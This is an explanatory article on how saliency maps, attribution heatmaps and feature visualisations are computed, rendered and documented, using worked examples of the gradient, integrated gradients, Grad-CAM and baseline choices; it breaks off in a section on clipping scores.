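# How saliency maps, attribution heatmaps and feature visualisations should be read and documented

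## What these images are and what is in dispute

Saliency maps, attribution heatmaps and feature visualisations are images that researchers make to find out what a neural network responds to. A saliency map scores each pixel of a photograph for its part in the network's answer, and a heatmap shows those scores in colour. A feature visualisation is an artificial image adjusted step by step until it strongly activates a chosen part of the network.

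These images appeal partly because people can take them in quickly. Anyone can spot a bright patch over a dog's face, but most people would learn nothing from a table of 50,000 numbers. Making the image requires many choices, however, such as which of the network's outputs to explain and what the colours stand for, and the finished image rarely shows those choices.

### A short vocabulary of neural networks

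A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. Each pixel is one number in a greyscale image, usually between 0 (black) and 255 (white), and three numbers in a colour image, for red, green and blue. An image classifier is a program that takes this grid and returns one number for each of its categories. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) worked with a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. It took a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and returned 1,000 numbers.

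An image network computes its output through a series of layers, each made up of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, replaces a negative total with zero (in most image networks), and passes the result to the next layer. The number a neuron produces for a particular image is its activation. During training, a computer adjusts the weights over many passes through labelled photographs until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. The methods that produce saliency maps and feature visualisations generally start from a trained network and don't change its weights.

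Zeiler and Fergus studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The neurons that share a set of weights therefore form a grid, called a channel or feature map. A high activation at one point on the grid means that the pattern those weights detect appeared at roughly that place in the image. Early layers tend to respond to edges and corners, and later layers to things like dog faces.

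The last layer produces the class scores, or logits. A logit can be any number, including a negative one, and Chris Olah and colleagues, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), suggest thinking of it as the evidence for a class. A final step called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose a classifier that knows only dogs and cats gives a photograph a score of 3 for dog and 1 for cat. Softmax turns this into a probability of 88% for dog. If a change to the photograph lowers the cat score to −1 but leaves the dog score at 3, the probability of dog rises to 98%, although the evidence for a dog has not changed. Explaining the dog score is therefore different from explaining the dog probability. The output one chooses to explain is called the target.

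The gradient for a pixel, a term from calculus, is the change in the dog score divided by the change in the pixel when that pixel brightens very slightly and everything else in the photograph stays the same. A large positive gradient means that brightening the pixel would raise the score, and a large negative one means that it would lower the score. Backpropagation computes all the gradients in a single backward pass through the network, which avoids running 150,528 separate trials. Training uses the same procedure, but it changes the weights and keeps the photographs fixed.

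A gradient describes the effect of only very small changes to one particular photograph. This would not matter if the network simply added up the pixels with fixed weights, because a given change to a pixel would then have the same effect in every image. Real networks are far more complex. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains that the gradient gives a straight-line approximation to the class score near one image. That approximation may not hold after a large change, such as removing a dog from the photograph.

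### The three kinds of image

A saliency map is an array of attribution scores for one input, in which each pixel, region or word has a score for its part in one output of the model. Simonyan and colleagues set out to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score, and used the gradient to do it. Zeiler and Fergus covered part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, and repeated this with the square at positions across the whole image. This also produces a grid of numbers, but each one measures the effect of hiding a whole patch, whereas the gradient measures the effect of a slight change to a single pixel.

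Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* treats such maps as a special case of scoring the parts of an input, which can also be the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. The scores can be positive for parts that push the output up and negative for parts that push it down.

A heatmap is a picture of these scores in colour, often laid over the photograph. Many people call the picture a saliency map as well, which can cause confusion when someone needs to know whether a feature of the picture comes from the scores or from the colouring. In the occlusion maps of Zeiler and Fergus, for example, the colours show the probability that remains when the square covers a given spot. The regions that matter most to the classifier are therefore blue, because the probability falls most when they are covered. Readers used to heatmaps in which red or bright means important would read these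 maps backwards unless they knew what the colours stood for.

Feature visualisations are used to find out what sort of image would produce a high output, rather than which parts of a given photograph affected an output. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the basic procedure, which they called activation maximisation, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They began with an image of random pixels, computed the gradient of one neuron's activation with respect to those pixels, changed the pixels slightly in the direction that raised the activation, and repeated this until the activation hardly rose any further. Simonyan and colleagues later did the same with the class scores of an ImageNet classifier, producing an image for each class they examined. The target can be a single neuron, a channel, a layer or a class.

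This procedure doesn't use a photograph as input, so its result describes the network in general and cannot explain why the network labelled a particular photograph as it did. Researchers also shape the image by adding a constraint, or regulariser, that pushes it towards something more natural, because the procedure otherwise tends to produce unrecognisable noise that activates the neuron strongly. Olah and colleagues warn that with the strongest constraints, which a second model learns from real images, it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the constraint.

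The names for these images are not settled. Zeiler and Fergus used "feature visualization" for taking real photographs that strongly activated a feature map and tracing the activation back to the pixels that produced it. By the definitions above, that is closer to a saliency map for an internal part of the network. In 2017 Olah and colleagues noted that the literature had also used "feature visualization" to mean attribution. Molnar's chapter lists seven names for saliency maps and the methods behind them, including "sensitivity map" and "feature relevance". A caption that gives only one of these names may leave a careful reader unsure which kind of image it describes.

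### Two meanings of "saliency map"

The term "saliency map" is older than its use for classifiers, and vision science still uses it in the original sense, for a map of which places in a scene stand out to a viewer. Itti and Koch (2001) trace the idea to a model of attention that Christof Koch and Shimon Ullman proposed in 1985. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A model of saliency-based visual attention for rapid scene analysis*, turned it into a computer program that picks out conspicuous places one after another. Such models compare each place with its surroundings in properties such as colour, brightness and edge orientation, then combine the comparisons into one map. According to Veale, Hafed and Yoshida (2017), in *How is visual salience computed in the brain?*, the map shows how conspicuous a place is but not why. For example, a yellow dot on a blue background and a motionless patch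 in a moving scene can receive the same value.

The second meaning dates from the end of 2013, when Simonyan and colleagues used "saliency map" for an array that ranks pixels by their influence on a classifier's output. Zeiler and Fergus had released their occlusion maps a month earlier, under the heading "occlusion sensitivity". Later works, including Molnar's chapter, often date both papers to 2014. Neither idea was wholly new. Simonyan and colleagues credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar use of the gradient in 2010, on a different type of classifier.

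Maps of the two kinds can look alike, but they show unrelated things. The vision scientist's map depends on the scene and on human eyesight, while the classifier's map depends on a particular network and a particular target, so one photograph has 1,000 maps if the network has 1,000 classes. A network can also respond to pixels that are not conspicuous to a person. Zeiler and Fergus found a feature map that responded to the grass in the background of photographs and not to the more conspicuous objects in the foreground.

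Researchers can check a map of human attention against recorded eye movements, but they have no such recording for a classifier. Molnar's chapter calls this lack of any ground truth the big issue with all of the classifier methods.

Everyday language often confuses the two meanings. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook that an AI model distilled from course notes, describes a pixel with a large gradient as one that the network is "looking at" (quotation marks in the original). The quotation marks are appropriate because a classifier has no gaze, and every pixel of the input enters the calculation. The gradient measures how the output would respond if the pixel changed. A bright patch on the most eye-catching object in the photograph is therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning than it seems, since the viewer's eye went to that object too.

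### From the model to the reader

Making a heatmap takes several steps, each of which involves choices. The first step concerns the model and its input, which may differ from the photograph the reader imagines. Zeiler and Fergus shrank each photograph until its shorter side measured 256 pixels, kept the central square, subtracted the average of all the images and cut out smaller crops. Anything outside a crop, such as an animal's paw, cannot receive a score. Simonyan and colleagues computed ten maps on ten cropped or mirrored versions of each photograph and then averaged them, which a reader cannot tell from the averaged map alone.

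The method comes next, including the choice of target and often of a baseline, a reference image against which the method measures each pixel's contribution. Molnar's chapter applies three common methods to the same network, using one photograph of a dog guarding a book and one target, the class "greyhound". Two of the methods highlight the dog and some of the area around the book, while the third highlights only the book.

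The method computes the scores, and rendering turns them into a picture. Rendering involves choosing whether to keep positive and negative scores separate, how to scale them, whether to cut off extreme values, how to smooth and enlarge the array, and which colours to use. Many of these choices discard information, so a reader cannot recover the scores from the picture alone. For instance, if the software stretches every map to the full range of colours, a map whose scores are all close to zero will look as bright as one with large scores.

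The reader brings assumptions about what bright or red means. The picture may also have a production record, which describes how it was made in enough detail for someone else to make it again. This record is the easiest part of the chain to leave out, because the picture looks the same without it.

Feature visualisations go through a shorter version of this process. They have no input photograph or baseline, and the result is already an image, so less rendering is needed. But the image still does not show some of the choices made in producing it. Erhan and colleagues ran the procedure from nine random starting images for each neuron and kept the result with the highest activation, though most of the nine were similar. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros and added the average of their training photographs to the result.

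### The dispute

People disagree about how much a reader has to know about the way such a picture was made. Some hold that nobody can read one correctly without knowing how its maker produced it. Molnar's chapter gives the clearest reason for this view. Where a method uses a baseline, the scores describe the difference between this image and the baseline, so a reader who does not know the baseline does not know what the colours mean. Others reply that if specialists have validated the method for the purpose and rendered the scores with care, the reader can rely on the picture much as people rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works. Still others think that these pictures should not support decisions at all, because nobody can yet establish that a given map reflects what the network computed. The lack of a ground truth supports their position, though Molnar's chapter only advises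 caution and the use of several methods side by side. A full production record would largely satisfy people who want an informed reader, but it would do little to reassure anyone who doubts that the scores reflect the network's computation.

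## Choosing the method, the output and the baseline

In Molnar's chapter *Saliency Maps*, the gradient and its variant SmoothGrad highlighted the greyhound, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. Such differences arise partly because the methods measure different quantities. This is easiest to see in an image small enough to work through by hand, such as one with two pixels, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. The first pixel is black and the second is white, so x = (0, 1). If the whole model is f = 3x₁ − 2x₂, its output for this image is −2.

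Anyone can see exactly how this model works, and yet there are several reasonable answers to the question of which pixel produced the −2.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The simplest method uses the gradient itself as the score:

score of pixel i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The standard notation for the gradient for pixel i is ∂f/∂xᵢ. For the two-pixel image the scores are (3, −2), so brightening the first pixel by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.03, and brightening the second by the same amount would lower it by 0.02. These scores describe how the output would change if someone altered the image. They don't divide the output of −2 between the pixels, and in this model they would be the same for every image.

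In a real network the gradient does vary from image to image, often erratically. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy that a person could not tell from the original. The gradient for a single pixel fluctuated sharply along the way, although the network classified every image correctly. They suspected that these fluctuations cause the speckle in gradient maps. Their remedy adds random noise to the photograph, computes a map for the noisy copy, repeats this n times and averages the maps:

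SmoothGrad score of pixel i = (1/n) × Σ scoreᵢ(x + noise)

Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they chose SmoothGrad's settings by eye. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values seemed to work best, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. SmoothGrad changes nothing in the two-pixel example, because the gradient is (3, −2) everywhere. In a real network, it gives the average sensitivity over many images close to the photograph, which may differ from the sensitivity at the photograph.

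Some of the noisy copies are not valid images. Both pixels in the example lie at an end of the range, so half the random changes to either one would make it darker than black or brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps, up to an estimated 12.6%, to such out-of-range values.

A second basic method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value:

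score of pixel i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

This gives (0, −2) for the two-pixel image. The scores now add up to the output, and each is the amount its pixel contributes. Smilkov and colleagues consider this a sensible measure of contribution for a model that only adds up weighted inputs. The first pixel scores zero because a black pixel has the value 0 and 3 × 0 is 0, even though the output is more sensitive to this pixel than to the second. Smilkov and colleagues point out that this method will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier correctly recognises the ball. The multiplication can also copy a sharp boundary between black and white from the photograph into the map, even where the gradient has no edge, so a crisp outline in the map is weak evidence that the network used that outline.

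Both of these methods rely on the gradient at a single point, and that gradient can be zero for a pixel that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for any larger input. At an input of 2, the gradient and the gradient times the input are both zero, although reducing the input to 0 would also reduce the output to 0. A real classifier's output can flatten in the same way. When Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, gradually brightened a photograph from black to normal, the output for the correct class rose early and then barely changed.

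To get around this, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which collects gradients along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline image, x′, and runs in a straight line to the actual image, x. The score is the pixel's total change multiplied by its average gradient on the way:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, and the integral is the average of the gradient over that path. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is exactly how much the output rose.

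The scores of all the pixels always add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. At each small step along the path, the output changes by the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient, so adding up all the steps gives the whole change. The plain gradient lacks this property. In the two-pixel example, its scores add up to 1, which is neither the output nor the change in output from a black image.

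Completeness does not determine how to divide the total among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues show that paths other than the straight line are also complete. Suppose a model returns the smaller of its two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight path the first input is always the smaller one, so it gets the whole score, (1, 0). Another method, from the theory of cost sharing, switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. Whichever input switches last gets the full point, so each averages ½. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but they say that preferring one of these two results over the other seems somewhat subjective. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021)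 uses a different path, which changes the least important pixels first. In its example, a photograph of a flower pot, this leaves less noise outside the pot.

### What the baseline changes

A baseline represents the absence of the thing whose contribution one wants to measure. The table shows the results of applying integrated gradients to the two-pixel image with three baselines.

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Score of pixel 1 | Score of pixel 2 | Sum of scores | Output for the image minus output for the baseline |
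|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 − 0 = −2 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −2.5 | −2 − 0.5 = −2.5 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −2 − 1 = −3 |

With a black baseline, the scores account for how much lower the output is for this image than for a black one. The two images differ only in the second pixel, so it gets the whole score. With a white baseline, the comparison is with a white image, which also has a higher output, and the whole score goes to the first pixel because it is black. Both results are correct and pass the completeness check. But a reader who sees one coloured pixel and one blank pixel cannot tell which comparison the heatmap shows unless the baseline is stated.

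A poorly chosen baseline can do harm in medicine. For *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023) interviewed a radiologist who worried that a software vendor might choose such settings badly. They give the example of a bone fracture that appears as black pixels in an X-ray. Many people use an all-zero image, which is usually black, as the baseline for integrated gradients. For a black pixel, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is then zero, so the score is zero whatever the gradient. The map would show the fracture as unimportant even if the network had relied on it to reach the right diagnosis.

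The problem also affects dark pixels that are not pure black. A pixel with a value of 0.05 has its average gradient multiplied by 0.05, and a pixel with a value of 0.9 has its average gradient multiplied by 0.9. If the average gradients are equal, the brighter pixel gets a score 18 times as high. The completeness check cannot detect this, because the scores still add up to the correct total.

Sturmfels and colleagues show that integrated gradients with any single-colour baseline cannot highlight pixels of that colour, even when they make up the main object. With a black baseline, the map for "killer whale" left out the black parts of the whale. They also describe a model that predicts a patient's risk from measurements including blood sugar. With a baseline of zero, a blood sugar of zero gets no score, even though it would be fatal, because the baseline wrongly treats zero as a neutral value.

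There are several alternative baselines. One sets each pixel as far as possible from its actual value. This prevents pixels from scoring zero because they match the baseline, but the result still contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it hardly represents absence. A blurred copy of the photograph seems more natural, but blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so that pixel may score too low. Random noise will match the real pixels in a few places by chance, so it's better to average over many random baselines. One can also average over photographs from the training data, which treats a missing pixel as one that could have had any of the values found in real images. The scores then take more computation to settle.

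To compare these baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measured how far the class score fell. Training photographs, random noise and the blurred baseline all did well. The blurred baseline did especially well when the pixels were removed by blurring, which suggests that a baseline may have an advantage when the test removes pixels in the same way that the baseline represents missing ones. Removing pixels also creates images unlike those the network was trained on. The researchers did not name a best baseline.

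Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is close to zero. If the baseline output is zero, the scores add up to the output itself, which makes them easier to explain. A black photograph often meets both conditions, which is why it became the usual choice. But a black X-ray could meet them too, so a baseline that follows this advice could still mislead the radiologist. The maker has to work out what a lack of signal looks like in the images being explained.

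### Methods that score regions

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, does not follow the gradient all the way back to the pixels. It stops at a convolutional layer, usually the last one, where each channel is a small grid of activations. For each channel k, the method computes the gradient of the class score for every cell of the grid Aₖ and averages these gradients into one weight. It then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds up the channels, and replaces negative totals with zero:

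weightₖ = average over all cells of ∂(class score)/∂Aₖ

map = max(0, Σₖ weightₖ × Aₖ)

In AlexNet and VGG-16, the two older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, the grid has 14 by 14 cells. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels therefore gets one number for each block of 16 by 16 pixels. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, which produces soft blobs. The exact outline of a blob has no meaning, because it shows finer detail than the grid contains.

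A Grad-CAM map also depends on the layer used. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise, because later layers respond to more complex things, such as parts of objects, but still retain their locations. Maps from earlier layers were much worse at distinguishing one class from another. A description of a Grad-CAM map is therefore incomplete unless it names the layer.

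The two-pixel model has no convolutional layer, but we can treat the image as a single channel with two cells to see what the averaging does. The gradients are 3 and −2, which average to a weight of 0.5, so the map is (0, 0.5). The map marks the second pixel as supporting the output, even though that pixel lowers it. A real network has hundreds of channels with separate weights, so its maps need not be this misleading, but Grad-CAM averages the gradients in the same way. If the model were 2x₁ − 3x₂, the weight would be −0.5 and the second cell would come out at −0.5. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the whole map would be blank.

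Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they want to show only what supports the chosen class, and they expect regions with negative values to belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps located objects less accurately. However, readers can't tell from the map whether a blank region had no influence or counted against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues also offer a variant that reverses the sign of the gradient to highlight regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class.

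Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the result of guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that drops negative values at each layer on the way back to the pixels. The fine lines come from guided backpropagation, and only the broad location comes from Grad-CAM.

Other methods need no gradients. They change the image and measure how the output changes, so they also work on a model whose internals are inaccessible. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus used, covers one patch of the image at a time, and the covering colour serves as a baseline. Covering the first pixel of the two-pixel image with grey raises the output from −2 to −0.5, and covering the second raises it to −1. The contributions are therefore −1.5 and −1, the same as in the grey row of the table, because the model just adds up its inputs. In a network that combines inputs in more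 complicated ways, covering one ear of a dog may change the output little while the other ear is still visible.

RISE hides random parts of the image many times and scores each pixel by the model's average output for the versions in which that pixel stayed visible. LIME usually divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and hides random combinations of them. It then finds the weighted sum that best approximates the model's outputs for those versions, and uses the weights as scores. SHAP, in its common form for images, also works with patches. It estimates how much the output changes on average when a patch is revealed, over the different combinations of patches that could already be visible. This is the same principle that gave each input ½ in the example of the smaller of two numbers. All three methods have to fill the hidden parts with something, so they also require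 a choice of baseline. The results of LIME and SHAP also depend on how the image is divided, because every pixel in a patch gets the same score.

Selvaraju and colleagues judged Grad-CAM by comparing it with occlusion. Across 2,510 images, the two methods' rankings of image locations had a correlation of 0.254, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation for guided backpropagation was 0.168. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than its competitors, which is true by this measure. But 0.254 is still a weak correlation, so readers shouldn't expect a Grad-CAM map to show how the model's output would change if part of the photograph were covered.

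### Which output the map explains

A map can explain any of the network's outputs, including ones it rejected. Selvaraju and colleagues gave a photograph of a fire hydrant to a system that answers questions about pictures, and asked what colour the hydrant was. The map for the answer "red" highlighted the red lower part, the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. All three maps look sensible, and a reader can't tell from them which answer the system gave.

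In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, until the network gave a probability above 99.99% to "airliner" and about 10⁻²⁰ to the dog. Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the two animals. They present this as a sign that the method is robust. It also means that a neat heatmap over a dog is no evidence that the network gave "dog" a high probability.

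Readers cannot reliably work out the target from the picture either. In the same paper, 43 online workers tried to identify which of the two kinds of object in a photograph each map depicted. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with guided backpropagation, whose maps for different classes are almost identical. When a network misclassifies an image, the maker has to decide whether to map the predicted class or the correct one. In *Saliency Maps*, the network labelled an octopus an eel with a probability of 70%, and the accompanying maps are for "eel", so a reader who assumed they were for "octopus" would misread them.

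The map also depends on whether the output is a class's score or its probability. Suppose the two-pixel model's output is its score for "dog", and the only other class is "cat", with a score of 3x₁ + x₂. Brightening the first pixel raises both scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gradient of the dog score is (3, −2) as before, but the gradient of the dog probability is about (0, −0.14), so the first pixel's attribution drops from the highest to zero. A map of the probability shows which pixels separate the dog from the other classes, which a map of the dog score leaves out.

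The gradient of a probability also shrinks as the network becomes more certain. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p equals p × (1 − p) times the difference between the gradients of the two scores, and p × (1 − p) falls from 0.25 when p is 50% to about 0.01 when p is 99%. Readers will not notice this if the software stretches each map to the full range of colours. Published methods use different outputs. Selvaraju and colleagues use the score for classification but the logarithm of the probability for captions, while Sundararajan and colleagues define integrated gradients for an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability.

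### Preprocessing, steps and random seeds

Software usually rescales a photograph's pixel values or subtracts an average before the photograph enters a network. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested whether this kind of preprocessing can change a saliency map. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network that took the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0. It had the same weights, but they adjusted the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift exactly. The two networks therefore gave the same output for every digit.

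Similarly, subtracting 1 from each pixel in the two-pixel example turns the image (0, 1) into (−1, 0), and the model becomes 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, which still returns −2. The gradient is still (3, −2), but gradient times input changes from (0, −2) to (−3, 0). This matches the table's result for the white baseline, because zero means white on the new scale. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros changes in the same way, whereas a black baseline, now −1 for each pixel, still gives (0, −2).

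Kindermans and colleagues found this pattern on the digits. The gradient maps stayed the same, gradient times input changed, and integrated gradients changed with a baseline of zeros but not with a black one. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method they combined it with. When they instead added a pattern of checkered boxes to every image, the boxes appeared in the maps for integrated gradients with either baseline. They also used a drawing of a cat to design a shift that made gradient times input produce an attribution they had chosen.

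Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should give the same map for two networks that treat the same images identically. That is reasonable, but the two-pixel example suggests a milder conclusion about integrated gradients. Any shift applied to both the baseline and the images leaves the scores unchanged. The maps changed because the rule for choosing the baseline ("use zeros" or "use the darkest value") gave a different image after the shift. A record that says "baseline: zero" is therefore of little use unless it also describes the preprocessing. If the average image has been subtracted from a network's inputs, for example, a baseline of zeros represents that average image, which may be a murky grey. They suggest normalising the data in a standard way, though they note that this does not protect against every transformation.

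Integrated gradients also requires choosing a number of steps, because a computer can't evaluate the gradient at every point on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise comparing this sum with the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, and adding steps if the two don't match. This is one of the few checks on a saliency map with a definite right answer, but it tests only the arithmetic, so a map that misses a black fracture can still pass.

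Some methods also give a different map each time they run. Boggust and colleagues list LIME, SHAP and RISE among them, and integrated gradients is another if its baseline is random noise. SmoothGrad also uses random noise. Recording the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws, makes a map reproducible but doesn't show how much the map would change with another seed. The radiologist Boggust and colleagues interviewed disliked this variation, because a small area of an X-ray can decide a diagnosis and comparing several maps takes time. A model developer in the same study welcomed it as a way to find several sets of pixels that could each justify the model's answer. Using more samples usually reduces the variation, and running the method a few times shows how much remains.

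### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Almost always, 22 of them applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They minded when the methods picked out different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Differences in the scores themselves did not bother them, since 24 of the 25 thought that scores from different methods were not comparable. One recalled a refused loan for which one method counted bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against.

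Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement among six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants with seven features each, the gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either in the second. We would expect this from the formulas, because the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution. In the two-pixel example, the first pair gives (3, −2) and the second, with a black baseline, gives (0, −2). Some results that seem contradictory to practitioners are therefore both correct, because the methods measure different things.

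The results for images are harder to dismiss. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but both scored the same large patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001, or practically none, and the correlations for other pairs of gradient methods were little higher. The fine scale may account for part of this low agreement, since two maps can highlight the same object and still rank its thousands of pixels differently. Krishna and colleagues also suggest that the size of the scored units matters.

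Agreement between methods can also mislead, because differently named methods can amount to the same calculation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports that two well-known methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, become equivalent to gradient times input for a common type of network with no added constants and a baseline of zeros.

Krishna and colleagues also studied how people respond when explanations disagree. They showed pairs of explanations of the same COMPAS prediction to 13 participants from universities and 12 from companies, and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When one of the disagreeing explanations came from KernelSHAP, they chose it two times out of three. The study was small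 and used a table of seven features instead of images, but Boggust and colleagues also found in their interviews that people had been choosing methods because they were popular or familiar.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) changes the model instead. It adds a penalty during training when explanation methods disagree, so that a developer can decide how much disagreement to accept. This spares people the confusion of conflicting maps, but training a model so that the methods agree does not in itself make them more accurate. Boggust and colleagues doubt that any one method suits every purpose, and recommend choosing according to the task. A developer who wants to know which small changes would alter an output has reason to use the gradient. A doctor who asks why one scan scored higher than a healthy one needs a baseline that represents a healthy scan, and averaging the two maps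 would answer neither question.

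## Turning scores into a picture

The methods described so far produce an array of numbers, which software must turn into colours before anyone can look at the result. Any one of these rendering steps can change what a reader concludes, but most take only a line or two of code, so they are easy to leave out of a paper.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and the target is the score for "dog". A method divides the photograph into six regions and gives −0.8 to the cat, −0.1 to a fence, 0 to the sky, 0.1 to the grass, 0.4 to the dog's paws and 2.0 to the dog's face. The face therefore raised the dog score most, the cat lowered it, and the sky had no effect. The table shows five ways of preparing these scores for colouring. A value of 1 gets the top colour of the colour map. The bottom colour stands for −1 in the row that keeps the sign and for 0 in the other rows.

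| Preparation | Cat | Fence | Sky | Grass | Paws | Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Keep the sign, divide by the largest absolute value | −0.40 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Take absolute values, divide by the largest | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Set negative scores to zero, divide by the largest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1 |
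| Min-max scaling | 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Take absolute values, clip at 0.4, divide by 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

### Colour channels and sign

Methods that follow the gradient back to the pixels give each pixel of a colour image three scores, one each for red, green and blue, but a heatmap shows only one score per pixel. Suppose a pixel's three scores are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1. Adding them gives 0.1, while taking the largest absolute value gives 0.5. If a second pixel scores 0.1 in every channel, its sum is 0.3 and its largest absolute value is 0.1, so the two rules rank the pixels in opposite orders.

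Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value across each pixel's colour channels for their gradient maps. This suits a measure of sensitivity because it shows how strongly the output reacts to the most influential channel. For a method such as integrated gradients, adding the channel scores is better because the pixel scores then still add up to the change in the output. Readers can't tell from the picture which rule the maker chose.

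The next choice is what to do with negative scores. If the software takes absolute values, the cat in the example gets 0.40 and the dog's paws get 0.20. A reader would conclude that the cat did more than the paws to make the network answer "dog", when the cat counted against that answer. Setting negative scores to zero, as Grad-CAM does, avoids this mistake but gives the cat the same colour as the sky.

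Smilkov and colleagues give a good reason to take absolute values in a gradient map. A dark ball on a bright background would have negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background would have positive ones, although the ball matters equally in both photographs. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, keeping the sign is more informative.

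This argument doesn't apply to scores that measure contributions. A negative contribution means that the region lowered the output compared with the baseline, whether the region is dark or bright. Dropping the sign does make the picture simpler, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to know which regions mattered at all. But the caption should then say that bright regions may have counted for or against the class. (Researchers also disagree about how absolute values affect randomisation tests, which check whether a map changes when random weights replace the learned ones.)

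### Scaling and clipping

Dividing by the largest absolute value leaves a score of zero at zero. Min-max scaling does not, because it subtracts the smallest score before dividing by the range:

scaled score = (score − smallest score) / (largest score − smallest score)

In the example, the sky becomes (0 + 0.8) / 2.8, or 0.29. On a colour map that runs from black through red and yellow to white, the sky would be red, although it had no effect on the output. Its colour also depends on the cat's score. If that score rose from −0.8 to −0.1, the sky would drop to 0.05 and look almost black, although its own score had not changed.

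Min-max scaling doesn't cause this problem if the smallest score is zero, as it usually is after someone has removed the negative scores. It can cause the problem when someone plots signed scores directly, because Matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, applies min-max scaling to an array of numbers unless the programmer sets other limits. An even, mid-range tint across the whole background is a common sign of this.

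Clipping caps extreme scores, because even a few can take up nearly the whole colour range and leave the rest of the picture dark. If one pixel in the example had a score of 200, the dog's paws would drop to 0.002 and disappear. Smilkov and colleagues found that some gradient maps came out almost entirely black for this reason, so they capped the scores at the 99th percentile.

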